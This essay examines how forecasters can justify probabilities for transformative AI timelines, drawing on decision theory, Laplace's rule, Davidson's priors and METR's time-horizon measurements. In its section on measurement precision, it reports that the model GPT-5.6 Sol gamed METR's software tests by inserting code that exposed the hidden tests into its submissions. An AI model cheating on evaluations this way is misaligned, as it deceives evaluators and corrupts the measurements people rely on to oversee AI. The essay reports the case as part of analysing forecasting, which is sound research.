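Many economists count a person's beliefs as rational if her choices satisfy Savage's axioms. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, argue that this standard is too weak. They imagine a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world, so he gives zero probability to being anything less. When he fails his exams, he updates his beliefs correctly and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. He is deluded, yet he may satisfy all of Savage's axioms. A forecaster who is certain that transformative AI will arrive by 2032 could explain away every disappointing result until then in the same way.

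Gilboa and his co-authors also think the standard is too strong, because a reasonable person may not have enough information for a single probability. Suppose you have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and then a stranger hands you another coin. You would probably say 50% for both, but only the figure for your own coin rests on evidence. The physical symmetry of a coin's two sides is at least some reason to say 50% for the stranger's. They see no such reason for a Martian who knows nothing about wars on Earth to give 50% to the next one. They say he should admit that he doesn't know.

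Alexander disagrees. He says that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%, and that people find this absurd only because they do know some relevant things, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

A timeline shows why 50% is a poor way to represent ignorance. If knowing nothing justifies a 50% probability that transformative AI arrives in the next five years, it also justifies 50% for each of the two five-year periods after that. These periods don't overlap, so the probabilities add up to an impossible 150%. A forecaster could instead spread her probability evenly over a list of options, but then the answer depends on the list. If she lists "within five years" and "not within five years", each gets 50%. If she lists "within five years", "five to ten", "ten to twenty", "later" and "never", each gets 20%. Her 20%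 could therefore have come from a list of five options and no evidence. Alexander is right that real forecasters are never this ignorant, but we still have to ask how much their knowledge narrows the range.

A betting price measures a forecaster's belief but gives no reason for it. Gilboa and colleagues describe Bob, who must choose between prizes that depend on whether there is a nuclear war in Asia within five years. Bob has no preference until he has thought about how likely the war is, and it would be odd if he had one sooner. Similarly, the forecaster would pay 20 cents for the ticket on transformative AI because she has already decided on 20%.

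Gilboa and his co-authors separate beliefs that a person can defend with objective evidence, beliefs that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, and beliefs that it contradicts. They call only the last kind irrational. A belief can therefore be permissible even if nobody else has reason to share it. Much of the difference between a forecaster who says 10% and one who says 40% may come from such beliefs, since both forecasters can explain the same results.

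### Credences that no test can reject

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2011) prove in *A Bayesian Model of Knightian Uncertainty* that, in an important class of cases, no one could determine whose credence was right, even with unlimited data.

Suppose a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and nobody can tell by looking which kind it is. The claim "this is a 70% coin" is easy to test, because we can toss the coin many times and count. But Carla is unsure, and gives a 20% probability to its being the 70% kind. Dev gives that 60%. We want a test that looks at an endless series of tosses and either passes or fails Carla's belief, and it must never fail a belief that is correct. If hers is correct, then

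1 = 0.2 × P(pass, if it is a 70% coin) + 0.8 × P(pass, if it is a 30% coin).

Neither of the probabilities on the right can be more than 1, so both must equal 1. Carla therefore passes whichever kind of coin it is. The same reasoning applies to Dev, so no such test can reject either of them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this is what Knight and Keynes had in mind. A person can have a probability for an uncertain matter and act on it, but no one can show objectively that it is right or wrong.

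In practice a test uses limited data and makes some errors. Suppose we allow it to fail a correct belief 5% of the time. Carla gave the 70% coin a probability of 20%, so if the coin is that kind, the test can fail her at most 0.05/0.2 = 25% of the time. But if Erin had given it only 1%, the test could fail her every time the coin was that kind, because a correct 1% belief would meet that outcome only 1% of the time, which is within the 5% allowed. The same is true of timelines. If transformative AI arrives by 2032, that will be strong evidence against a 1% forecast but won't refute a 20% forecast. If it doesn't arrive, that will be only weak evidence against either.

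However, the theorem depends on there being only one coin. If someone had a thousand coins from the same factory, she could find out what share were the 70% kind, and Carla and Dev would have their answer. Their disagreement also stops mattering fairly quickly if they can watch the coin being tossed. After 20 tosses with 14 heads, Carla's probability for the 70% coin is 99.5% and Dev's is 99.9%. Two people with very different timelines might converge in the same way, provided they agree about how likely each new development would be if transformative AI were close and if it were far off, but often they don't agree about this.

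### Moss's probabilistic knowledge

In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, the philosopher Sarah Moss (2018) says that a credence, such as a 0.4 credence that it is raining, can be knowledge in just the same way as a full belief. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains how unusual this is. For Moss, believing that snow is likely just means having a high credence in snow, not believing something about an objective chance, a frequency, the evidence or anybody's confidence. If our forecaster has knowledge in this sense, what she knows is not in any row of the table above.

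Moss represents the content of a belief as a set of probability functions. Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, gives the example of "it will probably rain", which corresponds to the set of all functions that give rain a probability above 50%. A person believes it if her credences are in that set. What a forecaster knows about timelines can therefore be vaguer than what she says. She might know that transformative AI is at least 2% likely to arrive within five years without knowing that it is 20% likely.

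According to Greco, Moss doubts that anyone can fully define knowledge, but she accepts some conditions for it. One is that lucky guesses don't count. If two errors in a forecaster's spreadsheet cancel out, her 20% may be sensible and still not be knowledge. Another is that a person must be able to rule out relevant exceptions. Suppose 60% of the people at a rodeo climbed the fence without paying, and Elwood is in the crowd. A 0.6 credence that he climbed the fence is justified, but Moss denies that it is knowledge, because nothing rules out that he is an exception.

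Knowledge also has to be true, and Easwaran (2018), reviewing Moss's book *Probabilistic Knowledge*, considers this the biggest worry about her theory. Transformative AI will either arrive by 2032 or not, so it is hard to see how "arrival by 2032 is 20% likely" could be true. Moss answers that calling it true adds nothing. "It is true that arrival is 20% likely" means the same as "arrival is 20% likely", so anyone who accepts the second should accept the first.

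MacFarlane doubts that this is enough. If you toss a fair coin and haven't yet looked at it, then on Moss's view you know that it is 50% likely to have landed heads. You also expect that when you look, you will know either that it certainly landed heads or that it certainly landed tails. But if it is true now that heads is 50% likely, what you will believe after looking is false, so it can't be knowledge. After you look, you will have to say instead that your earlier belief was false and that you didn't know. MacFarlane would solve this by making truth depend on the information of the person judging, which Moss rejects. On Moss's view, if people in 2032 know whether transformative AI has arrived, they will have to say that the forecaster's 20% was false, however well she reasoned in 2027. Whether she knew is therefore a bad question to ask about a forecast after the event.

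Greco raises a different objection, which is that Moss lets the standard for probabilistic knowledge vary with context, so in some contexts a person could truly be said to know things about Elwood from the crowd statistics alone. Moss replies that people often have a moral duty to remember that an individual may be an exception. Greco thinks this gives too little guidance to settle difficult cases, and he doubts that it helps at all where morality isn't involved. His doubt matters for AI forecasts because many timelines rely on the record of earlier technologies. A forecaster almost certainly can't rule out that AI is an exception to that record. If she can have probabilistic knowledge without ruling it out, we need a reason why, and a moral duty to individuals doesn't provide one because AI isn't a person.

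Moss gives a clear meaning to the claim that a forecaster has probabilistic knowledge. It seems quite possible to meet her conditions with a modest claim such as "at least 2%". A precise claim of 20% is much harder to defend, because the forecaster would need to explain why nearby numbers are wrong.

### The case against using AI risk estimates in policy

A government has to justify its decisions to people who disagree, so it may need more than a forecaster's sincere and coherent opinion. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction don't meet this standard. They say that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without seeing the evidence, and that an estimate for AI should get no more deference. They don't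 object to using such forecasts in research or private decisions, but they think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burdens fall unevenly. For example, restricting the release of open AI models would mostly hurt the people and companies who benefit from them.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic. She might point to past cases. Car insurers do this very successfully, and their estimates are accurate enough even if they vary by 20% or so depending on the data used. Political forecasters have a harder job. When they were forecasting Greece's exit from the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left, but they could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from other agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons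 with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster might instead have a reliable theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones happen. They can then use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate roughly how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor mention estimates of the computing power human-level AI would need, which rest on the assumption that it needs about as many computations as the brain and on a guess at how many the brain performs.

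Finally, a forecaster's record is not a good reason to trust her estimate of the risk of AI extinction, because no one has a record of forecasting anything like it. If someone who had called many elections correctly announced that aliens would land this year, her record wouldn't make the announcement more believable. Scoring rules are also very bad at detecting people who exaggerate tiny risks. In one long tournament, some experts' estimates differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers".

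### Replies to the argument

Alexander's post came before this argument, though it is often read as an answer to it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with the post. Alexander was arguing against people who think probabilities for unique events are meaningless. One of his points is that "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, but numbers can express how different those chances are.

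Alexander's other main argument is that subjective probabilities are useful. Suppose Samotsvety, a team of highly rated forecasters, gives a 17% chance that the president will be impeached. An oil trader who relies on the team's numbers will do better over the years than one who picks numbers at random. If someone insists that 17% is not really the probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and keep using it. This is a convincing reply to an objection about the meaning of the word. But the trader can check Samotsvety's record only because so many of its questions get answered. No one can check forecasts of extinction this way, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept everything Alexander says about the trader and still ask why a probability for AI should be as useful. Alexander concedes that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars landings or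 impeachment.

Some forecasters have replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that governments often have to judge risks with very little precedent. For instance, nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still need to judge whether a particular step would make their use in another more likely. These forecasters also think changes in a forecast can be informative. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate had risen to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. However, the Metaculus forecasters were following a visible crisis from week to week, and it is less clear what a similar rise in an extinction estimate would reflect.

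I find their strongest reply to be the one about Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice, which is

 that governments should choose policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates". Somebody has to decide how wide that range is, and leaving out the high estimates is itself a judgement about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a moral principle about who has to justify what, and someone who worries more about the people an AI disaster would harm without their consent might place the burden elsewhere.

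### From extinction to timelines

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for timelines, and they accept part of the reason. They think forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, is worthwhile because these events are neither unique nor rare and forecasters can build a track record on them.

The probabilities are also large enough to test. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 5% on independent questions, and the events happen a fifth of the time on average. After roughly 80 questions, the first forecaster has about a 95% chance of having the better Brier score. Forecasters could realistically answer 80 questions about AI over a few years, but many of these would depend on the same underlying trends and so provide less evidence than independent ones.

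But a good record on milestones supports only part of a timeline. Say our forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI systems will pass some demanding test of research ability within five years. She thinks transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving in that time if they pass and no chance if they don't, which is how she gets her 20% (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). A critic could accept her 50% but replace the 40% with 4%, and get 2%. Her record may support the 50%, but no one has a record of forecasts like the 40%.

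One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples shows how large this gap can be. Metaculus asked whether AI would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040, defining parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters together gave it 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but they thought such exams couldn't even show whether AI would replace workers. Their complaint about theory also applies to timelines, because the estimates based on the brain's computing power were meant to forecast when human-level AI would be possible.

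A timeline has a better basis than an extinction estimate to the extent that it depends on things people can measure along the way. The basis gets weaker as the threshold depends less on what AI systems can do and more on how much they change the world. Karnofsky defines transformative AI entirely by its effect on the world.

### Using a number that nobody knows

Even if the forecaster doesn't know that the chance is 20%, her estimate may be useful. Knight and Keynes, who denied that such numbers measure anything, expected people to act on something like them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote Keynes's remark that "the necessity for action and for decision compels us" to behave as if we had weighed each prospect by its probability.

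How much support a probability needs depends on what someone wants to do with it. An investor can reasonably use the forecaster's 20% if she has nothing better, and she bears the loss if it is wrong. A government preparing for job losses needs reasons it can show to taxpayers. If it wants to ban a kind of research, it needs reasons that the researchers could examine and dispute, which they can't do if the only reason is that a good forecaster said 20%. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to publish their evidence and methods along with their numbers.

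People who aren't used to probabilities can also misread them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They wouldn't call that optimism unless the figure were about a thousand times lower.

A forecaster can check numbers for consistency in a way that she can't check words. Suppose she gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving within five years. She also gives a 20% chance that an AI system will run a research laboratory unaided next year, and says that if this happened she would raise her 5% to 40%. These figures are inconsistent, because the laboratory scenario alone contributes 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%, to the probability of transformative AI. She has to change at least one of the three. She would probably never have noticed the inconsistency if she had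 called them "unlikely", "possible" and "much more likely".

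## What can past data say about an event that has never happened?

Transformative AI has never arrived, but forecasters can extrapolate from two kinds of record to estimate when it might. Researchers have tried since the 1950s to build machines that think as well as people do, and have failed every year so far. Over the same period, AI systems have improved, recently at measurable rates. The number of failed years doesn't reflect how close researchers have come, and the trend in AI's abilities doesn't show how much ability a transformation would take.

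### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far should be that it will rise tomorrow. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and that before the first sunrise every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, after r successes in n trials, the next trial succeeds with probability (r + 1)/(n + 2), as with the Pólya urn.

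For AI, each year is a trial and r is zero. On Laplace's assumptions, the probability of n failures in a row is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1),

and the probability of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more failures once n have happened. The chance of a success within the next m years is therefore

m / (n + m + 1).

Most accounts date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year from 1956 to 2020 counts as a failure, there were 65 failures, and at the start of 2021 the chance of success by the end of 2036 was 16/82, or about 20%. Tom Davidson made this calculation for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, although he counted 64 failures, which also gives about 20%. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually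 any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. This definition is based on ability and cost, so his figures are not probabilities for transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

Laplace's rule would give the same 20% to anything else that people started attempting in 1956 and had not managed by 2020, however hard it was. It also gives absurdly high probabilities at the start of a project. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, under the rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. Had they treated each day as a trial, they should have been 99.7% sure of success within a year. By 2021 the length of a trial hardly matters, since days and years both give about 20% by 2036, but the rule still needs some changes because it was so wrong in 1956.

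### Starting from a lower chance

Tom Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability, f, which the forecaster chooses. In the version he mostly used, the chance of success within the next m years, after n failures, is

m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting it to 1/300 gives a probability of 16/380, or about 4%, for AGI by 2036. A forecaster who starts with f = 1/X thinks there is roughly an even chance of success in the first X years.

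This formula also shows how much the 65 failures should change someone's mind.

| First-trial probability | Chance of success in 16 years, before any failures | Chance of success in 16 years, after 65 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failures are strong evidence against Laplace's starting point but change the other rows much less. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had split her confidence equally between f = 1/2 and f = 1/300. Sixty-five failures in a row had a probability of 1.5% on the first view and 82% on the second, so by 2021 she should have given the first less than 2% weight. Tom Davidson reweighted his own starting points this way and concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not a good reason for a very low probability by 2036. Anyone who wanted to go below about 5% had to think that, even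 in 1956, AGI looked likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

The forecaster also has to decide how firmly she holds her starting view. The report measures this in "virtual successes", and the formula above assumes one. In an example from Epoch AI, she starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, her probability for the next year falls to 1/200, but with ten it falls only to 1/110. When f is low, this choice makes little difference to the forecast for 2036, which depends mostly on f.

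### Choosing a reference class

To choose f, Tom Davidson looked at reference classes, which are sets of past cases that supply a base rate for a new one. One class contained about ten ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. Another contained technologies that had transformed work and society. He also looked at how long mathematicians had taken to settle famous conjectures. For each class, he inferred f from how many attempts had succeeded after a given number of years. He favoured values between 1/1000 and 1/100, and thought it would be hard to defend anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. In the formula above, those outer limits give probabilities of 0.5% and 12% for AGI by 2036.

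A class of ten cases gives only a rough rate. If three of ten projects succeeded within fifty years, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A larger class narrows that range but includes cases that are less like AI. A list of famous inventions also leaves out those that people attempted but never achieved, which makes success look faster than it was.

The main difficulty is that AGI belongs to all these classes at once, and more data wouldn't change that. Suppose half the members of one class succeeded within a hundred years, and half the members of another within a thousand. A forecaster who uses the first class gets a 9% chance of AGI by 2036, and one who uses the second gets 1.5%. Both calculations are correct, but the forecasters disagree about which similarities matter. The record of failures can't settle that disagreement because it is nearly as likely on one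 view as on the other.

The choice of trial raises the same problem. Calendar time may be a poor measure of effort, so Tom Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers had worked on AI, and each 1% increase in the computing power ("compute") behind the largest AI system to date. A year in which the largest system's compute doubles contains about 70 compute trials, compared with fewer than ten in a year when it grows by 10%. He expected both inputs to grow fast, which put many trials into the years before 2036. These were his probabilities for AGI by then, as he gave them in 2021:

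| Trial | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column assumes that serious work on AGI began only in 2000, so there are fewer failures to count. The later start matters when f is high, because the failures then lower the estimate a lot. With f at 1/300, it raises the calendar-year figure only from 4.2% to 4.8%.

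He combined these versions into a central estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, using weights he said he had set by intuition. The central version included a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. He presented the result as a prior, a starting point for someone isolated since 1956 who had since been told only the yearly inputs to AI research and that AGI didn't exist yet.

With data through 2020, the calendar-year version with f = 1/300 gave a 4.2% probability of AGI by 2036. If 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, it now gives 2.6%. The probability fell because ten years remain instead of sixteen, and the calculation doesn't take into account anything AI systems learned to do in those six years.

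### Extending a trend

The best-known measure of what AI systems have learned to do is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the task is, not how long the model works, because models usually finish much faster than people do.

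METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed, or estimates the time if it has no such record. Each model then attempts each task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to the results, which can be written as

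P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be much shorter. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 70 minutes.

METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the date of its release and fits a straight line, which means that horizons double at a constant rate. If each doubling takes d days, the time needed to go from a horizon of h₀ to a target H is

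d × log₂(H/h₀).

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time for AI time horizons of 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The following month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon METR now puts at about 12 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a model will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Getting there from 12 hours takes log₂(167/12), or about 3.8, doublings.

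| Period behind the trend | Days per doubling | Days for 3.8 doublings | Date, from early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 | 338 | Early January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 498 | Mid-June 2027 |
| 2019–2025 | 196 | 745 | Late February 2028 |

These dates are more than thirteen months apart, although they all come from the same series. The longest period smooths out more noise but includes years in which companies built AI quite differently. The shortest is closer to current conditions but includes few models. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that METR had only six data points when it first suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024. Choosing how far back to start the trend line is also a choice of reference class, with past months as the cases.

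A METR researcher learned in early 2026 how much this choice can matter. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that the leading model had a time horizon of about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By late February, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at more than halfway to that figure.

The doubling times in the table predate a correction METR made in March. A penalty in its software had made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less, so the January trends were probably a little too steep. A 20% error in the starting horizon equals about a third of a doubling, or 42 days of growth at the middle rate. The example combines these uncorrected rates with a corrected starting point, METR's 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

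The 167-hour threshold is arbitrary. If the forecaster required 80% reliability on a month's work, she would have to start from the model's 80% horizon, which was only a little over an hour. That horizon would have to double roughly seven times to reach 167 hours, which at the middle rate would move the forecast from June 2027 to August 2028.

### How precise the horizons are

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a true value of 5 hours would put the 167-hour mark at the end of November 2027, while 66 hours would have put it at the end of July 2026.

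The interval is wide because METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only with tasks the model fails, and it was running out of them. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* counts five tasks of sixteen hours or longer. In May 2026 METR warned on its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above sixteen hours, a tenth of a working month, were unreliable with those tasks.

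With so few long tasks, the horizon depends a good deal on the shape of the curve, and better results can even lower it. The formula implies that a strong model should almost never fail a very short task. Real models occasionally do, which makes the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than fifteen minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9.

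METR also found that leaving out its public tasks cut the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. Correcting for errors in the human times might lower leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. Most of these alternative estimates fall within the published intervals. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than any of these, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

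New tasks can change the trend as well as the individual scores. When METR moved to the January suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the models had not changed. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that only 14 tasks, in the range from one to four hours, determined the results for 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could have unintentionally trained its models for them.

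Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast progress in the record may have come from crossing this range, where difficulty barely rises. Nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off, or rises steeply, among tasks that take weeks.

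The most extreme case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In some runs, it slipped code that revealed the hidden tests into its submissions. METR (2026) published three results for the model.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
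| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

At 131 days per doubling, the 167-hour mark was about seventeen months away on the first count and five months away on the second. On the third, GPT-5.6 Sol had already passed it. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust, so it used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgment may well have been right, but because it relied partly on the trend, a forecaster can't count this result as new evidence for the trend.

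Errors of a factor of two or three are far too small to account for the long-run growth in horizons, which by Lee's figures went from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 1,440. But they are large enough to hide or imitate a change over a few months. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* makes this complaint, noting that the intervals for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially.

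Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. A long trend therefore usually has to combine several tests. METR replaced its own test suite in November 2026, in an update published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. The January doubling times come from the older suite, and the change from 165 days to 131 is a reason not to join results from the two suites into one trend.

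### From task length to transformation

The toy forecast in the first section had transformative AI arrive after N doublings of d days each. METR's data are about d, but to get a date, a forecaster must also choose N, which she can't infer from any trend in task length. If she thinks AI will transform the world once it can do tasks that take a person a month, the middle rate gives June 2027. A threshold of a year (2,000 hours) gives September 2028, and a threshold of a whole career (80,000 hours) gives August 2030.

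Perhaps no task length would be enough. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any eight-hour job. It measures task length by how long people new to a project take, and they are slower than staff who already know it. Its tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to grade. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks rarely limit resources or punish mistakes, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

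Progress on well-defined software tasks is some evidence about transformative AI, because a world in which models could not do even these tasks would be much further from transformation. But an improvement in these tasks needn't mean an equal improvement elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential growth in software and in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. If the horizon for one kind of work is a hundred times shorter than for software, that work is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years and five months at 131 days per doubling. If the economy can't be transformed without that work, the whole forecast moves back by the same amount.

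The November update included tests of some of the work that is hardest to score. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of those designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both exercises were small, but they concern judgement about what is worth doing, a large part of research.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than the trend would suggest. The length of tasks that models complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. This could be partly because employees hand over harder work as the models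 improve, which would keep the success rate down even if ability was rising quickly. Even so, people who use METR's trend to forecast economic effects should expect their forecasts to be too early until someone shows that the two move together.

### What has to stay the same

A trend will continue only if whatever produced it continues. For time horizons, that means companies must keep increasing compute, data and research effort at about the same rate, and a given increase must keep producing about the same improvement. If either condition fails, the doubling time changes, which economists call a structural break.

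The data so far can't exclude a break, even a gradual one. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because growth showed no sign of slowing. But growth that will level off looks exponential at first. Suppose horizons follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours. When the exponential trend predicts 12 hours, the S-curve is only about 1% lower, and when the trend predicts 167 hours it is 14% lower. METR's intervals are much too wide to detect either gap. (The authors of the *AI 2027* scenario have considered curves that bend the other way.)

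Limits on compute are the most obvious reason to expect slower growth. Suppose horizons double whenever a company triples its training compute. If shortages of chips, electricity or money stretch the time needed to triple compute from 200 days to 400, the doubling time for horizons also rises from 200 days to 400. *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. Part of the recent growth came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. A company that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can raise that amount fiftyfold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches 50%, it can at most double the amount without more compute.

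AI systems that do AI research would have the opposite effect. If better models help to build their successors sooner, each doubling may take less time than the last, and a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time, fitted to years of human research, would give dates that are too late. In November 2026 METR published evidence that this had begun, after examining Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company's scores on an index of many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

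It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this figure from the public version, including much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Outsiders can more easily examine the claim that progress sped up than the claim about what caused it.

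The speed-up is also hard to see without access to unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone with only the public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The difference matters for a forecast because a jump worth one doubling brings every later date forward by one doubling time, while a faster rate brings distant dates forward by much more than near ones.

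METR's finding comes from one company and one index, and points on that index don't convert neatly into hours of work, so a forecaster can't just divide 131 days by 1.9. The finding is still a good reason to doubt that the average of the past seven years will hold for the next two. If she accepts that there was a break in October 2025, she has only about a year of data on the new rate. If AI doing research caused the break, she shouldn't expect the new rate to stay constant.

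## How should a forecaster allow for the model being wrong?

A forecaster who extends METR's trend can try several doubling times, but the true date could be far outside her calculated range if the trend breaks or if no task length marks the arrival of transformative AI.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a simple way to include this possibility. They point out that a calculation only gives the probability of an event if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

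P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a model gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2032. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is sound, and if she learned that it wasn't, her probability would be 30%. Her overall probability is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 12.5%, and 9 of those 12.5 percentage points come from the possibility that the model is wrong.

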